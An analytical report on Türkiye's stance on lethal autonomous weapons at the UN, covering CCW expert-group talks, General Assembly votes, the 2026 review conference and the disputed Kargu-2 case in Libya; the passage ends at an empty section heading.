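# Türkiye's position on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations

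## What autonomous weapons are and how the UN decides on them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and the UN General Assembly in New York passed resolutions on them in 2023, 2024 and 2025. No treaty deals with them specifically. Türkiye, which makes and exports armed drones, has taken part in the Geneva talks since they began. It says that humans must remain responsible for such weapons, but it opposes a binding treaty and abstained on all three resolutions. It also wants the talks to stay in the Geneva forum, where a single state can block a decision.

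### From remote control to autonomy

The Bayraktar TB2, Türkiye's best-known armed drone, is remotely piloted. Software helps fly the aircraft, but a crew on the ground watches the live camera feed and decides whether a particular vehicle is a military target before releasing a munition.

A weapon can do some of this work itself while a person still chooses the target. For example, an operator might select a moving truck by marking it on the screen, and the drone then follows the truck round a bend and steers itself into it. Tracking and steering are autonomous functions here, as navigation and automatic landing are on many aircraft.

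No person picks the individual target of a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds something to strike, to attack any military truck inside a ten-kilometre square. The munition compares what its sensors detect with a stored profile and dives on the first match. The operator chose a kind of target and an area, and may learn only afterwards which truck it hit, or that it hit something else. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, also emphasises this step in its definition. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* reproduces that definition, which says the weapon "self-initiates or triggers a strike in response to information from the environment".

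One airframe could in principle serve in all three roles, depending on its software and how the crew sets it up. A country that sells airframes therefore has a direct interest in which of these roles the definition covers.

It is not always clear which weapons count as autonomous. Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down faster than a crew could react. The ICRC's definition, read literally, covers it. Yet Blanchard and Goussac (2025) observe in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the autonomous weapons already in service in the early 2010s had raised no significant legal or ethical concerns, which may be why early calls for a ban were treated with so little urgency. A definition broad enough to include the loitering munition may also cover defences that navies have used for decades, and exceptions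 for those defences may exempt the munition too. States argued for years over this problem and over what the word "lethal" adds. In September 2026 they settled on a working characterisation, a provisional description based on what a system can do.

### The Convention and its expert group

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 member states, called High Contracting Parties. The CCW applies two general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, to particular weapons. One forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the other forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts that contains both rules, but the ICRC holds that they bind every state as customary law.

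The Convention itself is a framework, and its restrictions are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States join each protocol separately, so a CCW member is not necessarily bound by all five. A treaty on LAWS within the CCW would be a sixth protocol.

Autonomous weapons came before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had called for a ban in 2012, and in April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to adopt national moratoriums. Brazil and France then suggested that the CCW parties discuss the weapons, and the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, to discuss the subject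 and write reports.

At the end of 2016 the parties created a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite the name, its members are government delegations. Any CCW party can attend, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can also take part. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles left open whether states should write a treaty, a declaration or nothing. The group could not agree on the content of its next substantive report, for the 2021 review conference. Digital Watch's history of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, records that the chair issued a summary instead.

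In November 2023 the parties narrowed the group's task to formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" here means draft paragraphs, on matters such as what counts as a LAWS, what states may not do with one, and who is responsible for the result. "Instrument" can mean anything from a protocol to a political declaration. By adding "without prejudging its nature", the parties postponed the dispute over which it would be, so Austria, which hoped for a treaty, and Russia, which opposed one, could work on the same paragraphs. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, held delegations strictly to this task. He describes it as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the final session's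 opening.

The chair worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised and recirculated as the talks went on, keeping what seemed close to agreement. Delegations met formally for 30 days over three years and spent many more hours in informal consultations. The June 2026 version went into a draft report in July, the chair suggested further wording in August, and the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due that November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument after Russia refused the word "negotiate".

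### What consensus does

Under consensus, decisions are adopted without a vote. The chair proposes a decision, asks whether anyone objects, and brings down the gavel if nobody does. A delegation can let a text pass without liking it, and can put its own interpretation on the record without objecting. Türkiye recorded its interpretation on 4 September, a few hours before the report was adopted.

A single objection stops a decision. This applies to the final text and to the smaller decisions before it, including the mandate that allows talks to happen. Often nobody has to object formally, because a chair who expects a paragraph to fail will remove it first. A week after the September report, states met to prepare the review conference. In the record of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had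 forced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. Both states had still joined the consensus.

The consensus rule favors opponents of a treaty, because an objection from any one of the 128 parties is enough to block it. If talks fail, existing law stays as it is, which is what opponents want.

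Opponents care about a treaty they don't have to join because it can still affect them. It can stigmatise a weapon, make buyers and suppliers nervous, and over the years contribute to customary law. India, which does not want a treaty written in haste, told the same September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies and creating parallel sets of rules. For a country with a drone industry, a veto over the treaty's adoption is worth more than the right to refuse to sign it.

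There is also a respectable case for consensus. Japan, India and South Korea argued that the CCW matters because the main military powers belong to it, and rules those powers reject would not cover many of the arsenals in question. South Africa wants negotiations to start but warned against moving them out of the CCW. Campaigners answer that the powers' presence has achieved very little in a decade. Article 36, a British group named after the weapons-review provision of Additional Protocol I, wants a forum open to all states "where progress cannot be blocked".

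### Voting in New York

The General Assembly is the obvious candidate for such a forum because it decides by majority. All 193 UN member states belong to it, including those outside the CCW. A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state also has a seat. The committee votes in the autumn and reports to the full Assembly, the plenary, which votes again, usually in December. The two tallies can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes and a few change their minds, so it matters which tally a source cites.

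These resolutions do not bind states. In the first, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly stressed that the problem was urgent, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report, and put the subject on the next year's agenda. In 2024 it arranged informal consultations, held in New York in May 2025. The 2025 text went further and called on the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign coalition for a ban, reported from the First Committee.

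None of this looks threatening to opponents of a treaty. Officials told Blanchard and Goussac in confidential interviews that pro-treaty states seemed to be keeping the New York track modest on purpose, so they would not lose a small group of mostly Western governments that accept only the CCW as a forum. But the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016, when a majority voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. A conference adopted that treaty the following year without the nuclear-armed states. A vote on a mild resolution about LAWS is therefore also, in a small way, a vote on whether the Assembly should handle the subject.

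A state can vote yes, vote no, abstain or be absent. A resolution of this kind passes if the yes votes outnumber the no votes, so abstentions and absences do not affect the result. An abstention is recorded, and it shows that the delegation was present and chose neither to support nor to oppose the text. The delegation might dislike one paragraph, dislike the forum, or be reluctant to offend someone. The best guide to its reason is the explanation of vote, a short statement that a delegation may make before or after the vote. An absence is much weaker evidence of a state's position, because a small mission may have had nobody free to attend.

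Delegations can also ask for a separate vote on one paragraph before the vote on the whole text. A paragraph that loses is removed, but usually it survives and the vote shows who objected to it. A government that supported most of the 2025 resolution but disliked the words about future negotiation could have voted against that paragraph and then for the resolution. Separate votes therefore reveal more about states' positions than the final tally does, especially for states that end up abstaining.

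### The choices before states

States disagree about what kind of document they want, if any. By September 2026, 130 states had expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, and 70 of those were CCW parties, a majority of the membership. The smaller figure is more informative because it counts states that committed to a particular next step, although they were endorsing drafts from before the cuts of the final week. Other states would prefer a political declaration, or a technical document that gathers existing law and good practice. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules and say that existing law suffices, as Le Poidevin (2026)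 reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

The dispute over the forum follows only partly from this. Switzerland, for example, wants a binding treaty but wants it negotiated in the CCW. Those who have given up on the CCW can cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which a group of willing states negotiated outside it. Panama has raised Article 8 of the CCW as a middle route, because it allows a majority of the parties to have a conference called to consider a new protocol.

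States also disagree about what any new rules should contain. Many favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The UN Secretary-General's version would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and would set limits on all others. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC calls for a new CCW protocol. Since 2021 it has wanted the banned tier to include weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and weapons that target people. Russia sees no convincing case for any added prohibition or restriction, and would let each state decide the form of human control.

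Blanchard and Goussac point out that a document can sort weapons into two tiers, forbidden and restricted, while only describing what international humanitarian law already requires, though diplomats often speak as if the two-tier approach and existing law were opposites. France reads the September 2026 report, which is not binding, as confirming the two-tier structure. States disagree about whether either tier should contain new rules.

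Türkiye opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation said on 4 September 2026 that the GGE's work should not even serve as a step towards one. Türkiye will accept a non-binding framework that records where states agree. It wants the work to proceed by consensus and to stay in the CCW, which it had called "the right forum" in a working paper two years earlier (Türkiye, 2024). It was ready to accept the prohibitions and requirements in the September report on the understanding that they add nothing to each state's existing obligations.

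## Türkiye's opposition to a binding treaty

On 4 September 2026 Türkiye told the GGE that opposing a binding treaty was its "consistent position". It does seem to have opposed one since at least April 2018, but its reasons have changed. In 2018 it said that fully autonomous weapons were hypothetical. By 2026 its arguments were about the forum, the legal effect of the text, and research and industry.

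### Statements from 2016 to 2026

On 11 April 2016, at the third informal meeting of experts, Türkiye affirmed the "need for human control and accountability for such weapon systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) quoted those words in a letter to the Turkish foreign minister and added that Türkiye had said such weapons did not exist. In April 2018, Türkiye rejected a ban treaty because it considered fully autonomous weapons "an issue which is still hypothetical".

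This chronology has no Turkish statements from 2014, 2015, 2020, 2022 or 2023, though Türkiye may have spoken in any of those years.

In June 2016 Human Rights Watch wrote to Türkiye's interior minister about a press report that the defence company Aselsan was building gun towers for the Syrian border. The towers would reportedly activate when anything came within 300 metres. Türkiye's mission in Geneva replied in March 2017 that the project would include no autonomous weapons and that there were no plans to install weapons of any kind.

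The 2019 letter concerned the KARGU, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. A promotional video from April 2018, the same month as the "hypothetical" statement, advertised the drone as able to attack autonomously once someone had entered the target's coordinates. STM had also told a newspaper that the drone would use artificial intelligence and facial recognition to locate targets. This second claim is more relevant because a drone that searches for its own targets comes close to the definition of a LAWS. The campaign asked whether Türkiye meant to let the KARGU attack without human control, and did not claim to know the answer.

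The same letter cited a December 2018 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Turkish respondents, the highest share in the 26 countries surveyed, opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The government's position evidently does not come from public support for these weapons, although people can oppose a weapon without wanting a treaty about it.

Türkiye was not among the 30 states that had called for a ban by August 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). Human Rights Watch also listed Türkiye among the countries investing in autonomous weapons, though not among the six it considered heavy investors.

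Türkiye spoke at least eight times in the GGE's 2021 meetings, judging by the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). In August it spoke on how to characterise the weapons and on the human role in using them. In December it spoke on the opening day of the final session but is not listed on the other four days, when Russia, India and the United States spoke repeatedly. The lists give speakers' names but not the texts of their statements, so they do not show Türkiye's position on a treaty that year.

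In its next two statements, Türkiye took no position for or against a treaty. Only one sentence of the November 2024 working paper was about LAWS, and in it Türkiye called the CCW "the right forum". Most of the rest was about Gaza, Lebanon and arms transfers to Israel. In October 2025 Türkiye told the First Committee that LAWS "remain a matter of strategic importance" and that "meaningful human control" should guide military AI.

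In September 2026, Türkiye rejected using the GGE's work even as the basis for a binding instrument. The "consistent position" is therefore based on two explicit rejections more than eight years apart. Nothing Türkiye said in between contradicts them, and its emphasis on human control goes back to 2016.

### The hypothetical weapon

Türkiye's 2018 argument takes up only a few words in the campaign's letter, so its reasoning has to be inferred. Presumably, Türkiye reasoned that a ban has to describe what it bans and that nobody can describe a weapon that does not exist, so a treaty written at that point would be guesswork and might ban useful systems by accident.

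States that want a treaty say the weapons have since come into use. Ireland told the CCW's preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous systems "are increasingly employed on the battlefield", according to the United Nations transcript. New Zealand had said the day before that their development and use were accelerating. Neither state named a weapon or a war, and both were arguing for negotiations, so their remarks are weak evidence about any particular system.

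The argument's deeper problem is that it depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If the phrase means a machine that fights with no human involvement, such weapons may still be hypothetical. The working characterisation of September 2026 is much broader. According to the United Nations' record, the GGE's chair explained that what matters is what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function. A weapon that can find and attack targets by itself therefore counts even if its manufacturer designed it mainly for something else. Blanchard and Goussac observe that autonomous weapons were already in service in the early 2010s, which suggests that, on a broad definition, the premise was wrong when Türkiye stated it.

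Even a hypothetical weapon can be worth banning. The CCW parties prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The best reply is that a blinding laser is easy to describe and has one purpose, whereas autonomy is a set of functions that almost any weapon can have. I think this reply has some force, but it concerns how hard a ban would be to draft and no longer relies on the claim that the weapons do not exist.

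### The consensus forum

Türkiye said in September 2026 that the discussions are "most productively pursued" in the CCW and by consensus, but did not explain why. Singapore gave the fullest argument for that view at the preparatory meeting. It called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but warned against a premature one, which would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons stayed out. The day before, the United States had said that the CCW has the necessary legal, military and technical expertise, according to the United Nations transcript.

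Türkiye has used similar reasoning about nuclear weapons, telling the First Committee in October 2025 that disarmament demands realism and "the active participation of nuclear-weapon States". It did not apply this argument to LAWS, but the two positions are consistent. In the same speech, Türkiye praised the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, so it does not object to arms treaties in general.

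One objection to requiring consensus is that the states with most reason to use their veto are often those whose weapons the rules would restrict. Sri Lanka, which wants a treaty, said at the preparatory meeting that consensus is important but "should not be an obstacle". The talks have gone on for more than ten years without a negotiating mandate, so "productively" is hard to defend as a description of them.

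Singapore's argument still needs an answer. A treaty without the major powers could at least restrain the states that join, including some that might otherwise buy or build the weapons. Human Rights Watch cites the mine ban treaty and the later treaty on cluster munitions as examples. Türkiye joined the mine ban treaty in 2003, although the United States, Russia and China had not.

The mine ban precedent weakens any claim that a treaty is pointless without the major powers, but the comparison is limited. Mines are old, cheap and easy to recognise, while autonomy is largely software, and many armies expect to depend on it. A state that gave up autonomy while its rivals did not might therefore lose more than one that gave up mines.

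### Convergence without obligations

Türkiye would accept a framework "capturing areas of convergence among states", much as the September report does. Türkiye attached several reservations even to that report, mostly about existing law and human control.

The 76 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's drafts draw the opposite conclusion from the same text and see convergence as a reason to start writing rules. In the final week of the GGE, Brazil delivered a joint statement for 47 states, and Algeria delivered one for the African parties. Ireland said both groups were clear that the outcome should serve as a basis for future negotiations.

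A text limited to what everyone accepts may also leave out the most important points. Brazil complained that the final report no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system came to act as it did). The ICRC called the report a "missed opportunity" because it restated general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons.

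A reasonable argument in Türkiye's defence is that governments accept wording in a non-binding report that they would fight over in a treaty. If the majority then treats that wording as a draft treaty, cautious governments will concede less next time, and the talks will produce reports with even less substance.

This is a good reason to refuse to treat the September paragraphs as agreed treaty language, but a weaker reason to reject them even as a starting point, because negotiators could reopen every paragraph and no state would have to join the resulting treaty. Norway, for example, wanted the unresolved issues settled during negotiations.

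Two parts of Türkiye's statement are in some tension. Türkiye called the elements "a solid basis for carrying this work forward" and said they did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument, but later ruled out a binding one. The two positions are compatible if the first describes what the report leaves open and the second describes what Türkiye wants. Even so, Türkiye is asking for more than the GGE's mandate, which is neutral on the kind of instrument.

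### Research and industry

Türkiye also said that nothing in the report should affect states' ability to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", or be read as requiring them to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. These are the concerns of a country with products to protect, and they are hard to reconcile with calling the weapons hypothetical.

Türkiye has not said that it opposes a treaty because it exports drones, and its sentence about industry concerned how to read a non-binding report. Exports are a plausible motive, since new rules could raise costs or put off buyers, but they need not be the whole explanation. India has also asked that rules not impede legitimate research, and it worries about stigma and parallel sets of rules as well.

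The word "legitimate" limits what Türkiye's wording protects. If a treaty banned a type of weapon, developing it would no longer be legitimate for the states that joined. The wording therefore protects only what remains lawful and doesn't establish what should be lawful. Supporters of the two-tier approach can also answer that most military autonomy would fall outside the banned tier, so uses such as navigation could continue as before.

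Türkiye's concern about disclosure is more specific and harder to dismiss. Norway, Ireland and Mexico regretted that the report no longer included traceability. Checking whether a weapon is traceable requires examining how it works, and a company may fear that inspectors or foreign customers will ask for its code. A treaty could leave that examination to each state's own authorities, but other states would then have to trust the results. Türkiye has not said which arrangement, if any, it could accept.

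### What Türkiye supports instead

Türkiye's alternative is a non-binding framework in the CCW and voluntary work on responsible military AI. In May 2024 it hosted a regional workshop in Istanbul for REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of international meetings that began in the Netherlands in 2023. REAIM covers military uses of AI beyond weapons, and its summits produce non-binding documents. Regional organisations and countries from south-eastern Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia took part in the workshop. In its 2024 working paper, Türkiye presented the workshop as part of its support for transparency, accountability and humanitarian considerations, but reported no results.

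REAIM is outside the CCW, so Türkiye evidently accepts some work elsewhere. It seems to prefer the CCW as the place for states to write any rules on LAWS, but it is comfortable discussing good practice in other forums.

In the same working paper, Türkiye accused states that continued to export weapons to Israel of contradicting the commitments in a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which Türkiye had endorsed. This shows that Türkiye is willing to hold other governments publicly to non-binding commitments, which is roughly how a declaration on LAWS would have to work. It also shows the limit of this approach, because by Türkiye's own account the exports had continued.

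### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW parties had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the September report. Before then, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and producing a draft protocol by the end of those talks (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable in his draft mandate of 23 October, with 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

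The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, Løvold reported, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. At the halfway point, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

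The proposal then became weaker. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. On Friday the text in the closed meeting referred to a "framework protocol", then a "protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

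States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The word "elaborate" leaves a protocol possible, but states did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the talks will run for two more years.

Løvold says that Russia played the main role in the final hours and that the United States also weakened the text. Israel's role is less clear. The summary of CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) listed Israel with the United States and Russia among the arms producers whose opposition had weakened the agreement. About three hours later, the summary of an updated version, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), mentioned only the United States and Russia.

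Løvold does not mention Türkiye. Brief searches of the UN's transcripts and its disarmament document library found no Turkish statement from the conference, and Türkiye had not spoken in the 8 September preparatory debate on the next mandate. It may still have spoken in November, especially since much of the bargaining took place in private.

The result gives Türkiye the forum and decision rule it had asked for and postpones the question of a treaty, but this does not show that Türkiye helped bring it about. Russia's objections were enough to stop a mandate to negotiate, so Türkiye could have shared them and stayed quiet. It could equally have pressed for the weaker wording in private, or been ready to accept a stronger text for the sake of consensus.

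Supporters of a treaty have other options. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to a procedure available within the CCW if states could not agree on a mandate. Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. If they do, Türkiye will have to decide whether to attend negotiations it cannot block.

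## What Türkiye accepts on human control and existing law

Türkiye made its most detailed known statement on the law of autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, the last day of the GGE. It said it was ready to join consensus on the final report "on the clear understanding" that the elements do not create new legal obligations or change existing ones. It then explained how it interpreted particular paragraphs.

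Türkiye had planned to speak after the group adopted the report, but the talks were running late, so it spoke that afternoon on the basis of "the paragraphs we agreed on so far", according to the United Nations transcript. The chair promised to put the statement on the record, and no other delegation asked to respond. The session documents listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) include a Turkish working paper, which may be the written version of the statement.

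The paragraph numbers Türkiye cited refer to the text discussed that afternoon and may differ from those in the adopted report. Legal reviews of weapons were in paragraph 39 when Mexico discussed them on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), but in paragraph 37 when Türkiye discussed them two days later.

A statement like this is evidence of what Türkiye thought it was agreeing to, though it doesn't change the report. Other governments can consult the statement if they later disagree about what the consensus meant.

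### The working characterisation

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the report covers. An earlier version, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so it includes the whole system and not just the munition. On 4 September the chair confirmed that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose or primary function.

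The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. Choosing a class of targets in advance does not take a weapon outside the characterisation, because the system then decides which members of the class to attack. The chair's explanation implies that choosing a specific group can do so.

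Türkiye spoke next and began by saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25, but it briefly returned to the paragraph to call the characterisation "descriptive" and without prejudice to future understandings. Türkiye thus did not challenge the chair's explanation, but it kept the option of arguing for a narrower definition later. A drone manufacturer might well prefer a narrower definition, since a capability test can cover an aircraft because of a single software feature that its buyers seldom use.

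### "Must" and existing obligations

Delegations disagreed over the verbs in the report. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations could not accept "shall", which they associated with treaties, and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things.

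Other paragraphs kept the word "must". Türkiye listed six and said there were more. It reads "must" as referring only to obligations a state already has, and as applying to each state only to the extent of those obligations.

The July draft, for example, prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this as an application of the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains that ban and the detailed treaty rules on choosing targets. It is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, but these mainly protect people such as prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands.

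Customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it, can fill the gap. The ICRC holds that it does here.

Türkiye did not deny this. It said only that accepting the report's wording did not mean acknowledging that the wording reflects "settled rules of customary international law". So nobody can cite the September consensus as proof that Türkiye agreed that it does. Many international lawyers accept that a state may not be bound by a new customary rule if it objects persistently while the rule is forming, which gives governments a reason to record their doubts early.

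These two understandings reinforce each other because "must" covers only what the law already requires, and Türkiye has conceded nothing about what customary law requires. When it is unclear whether a rule is customary law, each state can rely on its own view.

Other delegations shared part of this position. The United States noted on 3 September that delegations are party to different treaties, and wanted the text to distinguish legal rules from everything else. Portugal said that the group was "not codifying or developing new international law". The chair had also reworded several paragraphs to reflect varying national obligations. Türkiye was unusual mainly in spelling out the consequences for a state that is not party to Additional Protocol I.

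### Weapons reviews and disclosure

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a LAWS, reviewers would want to know how reliably the software tells a military truck from a civilian one, and how it behaves in untested conditions. Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Delegations also discussed reviewing later modifications, because a software update can change what a drone attacks.

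Türkiye understands the paragraph to mean that each state conducts these reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". Article 36 does not bind Türkiye, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires reviews, so on Türkiye's reading the paragraph gives it no new duty to conduct them. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, asked the group in March to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from this part of the draft, so that the measures there could become legal rules.

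Türkiye did not say whether it conducts legal reviews of its weapons, but it may do so voluntarily. The United States, which is also outside Additional Protocol I, has required them since 1974. Even if Türkiye joined the Protocol, other governments might not learn much about its reviews, because Article 36 does not require states to publish them.

Türkiye's point about not having to share source code would have mattered more under the July draft, which called for LAWS to be traceable and explainable. When the chair presented the adopted report, he or she described a weaker requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a system in different circumstances. A manufacturer could probably meet much of this requirement with test results and clear operating limits, without sharing source code.

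### Control and human judgment

The July draft required human judgement and control over LAWS, and four subparagraphs set out how to exercise them. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty praised the draft's emphasis on the human role. The chair said the adopted elements still require control and human judgement, although several states regretted cuts elsewhere.

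Türkiye said that these terms "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

Few participants were asking for constant control. The ICRC, for instance, would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, but would allow the rest to attack objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, and nothing else.

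The disagreement over a new legal standard is more substantial. IHL already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions, but it does not set a minimum level of human control over a machine. If "control" adds nothing to these duties, a commander who fulfils them has complied with the law, even if nobody could have called the weapon back. If it is a separate standard, the commander might also have to limit how long the weapon searches or keep a way to stop it.

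Türkiye's earlier support for "meaningful human control" is compatible with its September statement if Türkiye regards such control as good policy rather than a separate legal duty. Its 2025 submission on military AI also fits this reading. In it, Türkiye listed human oversight among the challenges and said it would support standards for the responsible use of autonomous weapons, and such standards need not be law.

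Türkiye's last point on control has the widest practical reach. It said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, "including" self-protection and navigation, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Those parameters could be an area, a time limit or a list of target types. Hardly anyone objects to autonomous navigation, but "including" makes the two functions examples, so Türkiye's understanding could also cover selecting and attacking targets.

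### How the readings apply to particular missions

Suppose soldiers watching live video identify a column of six armoured vehicles and send a loitering munition against it. The munition selects which of the six to hit. The soldiers have determined the group themselves, so a munition that could only select targets within such a group would presumably fall outside the characterisation.

Whether the same munition is a LAWS is less clear if it can also search for targets by itself. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it is one even on this mission, but his explanation of a "specific group" suggests that the soldiers' choice matters. States could easily disagree about this later. Türkiye's understanding on control causes little difficulty here, since people chose the column and authorised the attack. They would still have to consider what might change before the munition arrived,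 such as civilian cars joining the column.

Now suppose the soldiers set the munition to find any vehicle of a given type in a valley during the next two hours. The munition selects the vehicle, so it is clearly a LAWS. The vehicle type, the valley and the time limit are all parameters that a human has authorised, so Türkiye's understanding would seem to allow the attack, provided existing law does.

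The danger to civilians depends heavily on the type of vehicle. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A civilian bus can become one while it carries soldiers, but the ICRC warns that it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier versions of the rolling text restricted LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature. The July draft dropped this restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Türkiye's statement contains no such limit.

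Navigation alone does not make a drone a LAWS, because a drone that steers round a storm on its way to an approved destination is not selecting or attacking anything. Self-protection might make it one, since a drone that automatically shoots at an incoming missile, or at the launcher that fired it, is engaging a target. A definition based on primary function might have excluded a surveillance drone with this kind of defence, but a definition based on capability seems to include it. This may be why Türkiye wanted its understanding about self-protection on the record. Its wording covers both shooting down the missile, which usually endangers few people, and firing at the launcher, which can kill its crew and anyone nearby.

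### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over whether an autonomous attack has taken place concerns a Turkish-made weapon. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo there, reported on the previous year's fighting between the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli and forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as STM's Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. According to the Panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

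The Panel did not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or anyone killed by one. Its sentence about the convoys also covered remotely piloted drones and other loitering munitions, so it does not show which weapon hit which target. Some news reports nevertheless took the passage to describe the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. His statement leaves open the main question of whether the operator had chosen the particular target, since an operator could press a button either to mark one truck on a screen or to launch a munition to find any truck in a valley. Mission logs might show whether the operator had chosen the target, but the Panel's report contained none.

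The Kargu-2 would be a LAWS under the working characterisation if it had the capability the Panel described, even if operators in Libya had chosen every target. Whether they did still matters for judging each attack. On Türkiye's understanding, a strike without a data link could be permissible if someone had authorised the mission parameters and the attackers had complied with IHL.

The Libyan case also raises the problem of transfers. On 3 September, Armenia expressed regret that the revised draft did not address the transfer and possible diversion of autonomous systems, according to the United Nations transcript. Even a careful review by the manufacturer's government would not control which parameters a foreign army sets after delivery.

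### Whether the understandings empty the text

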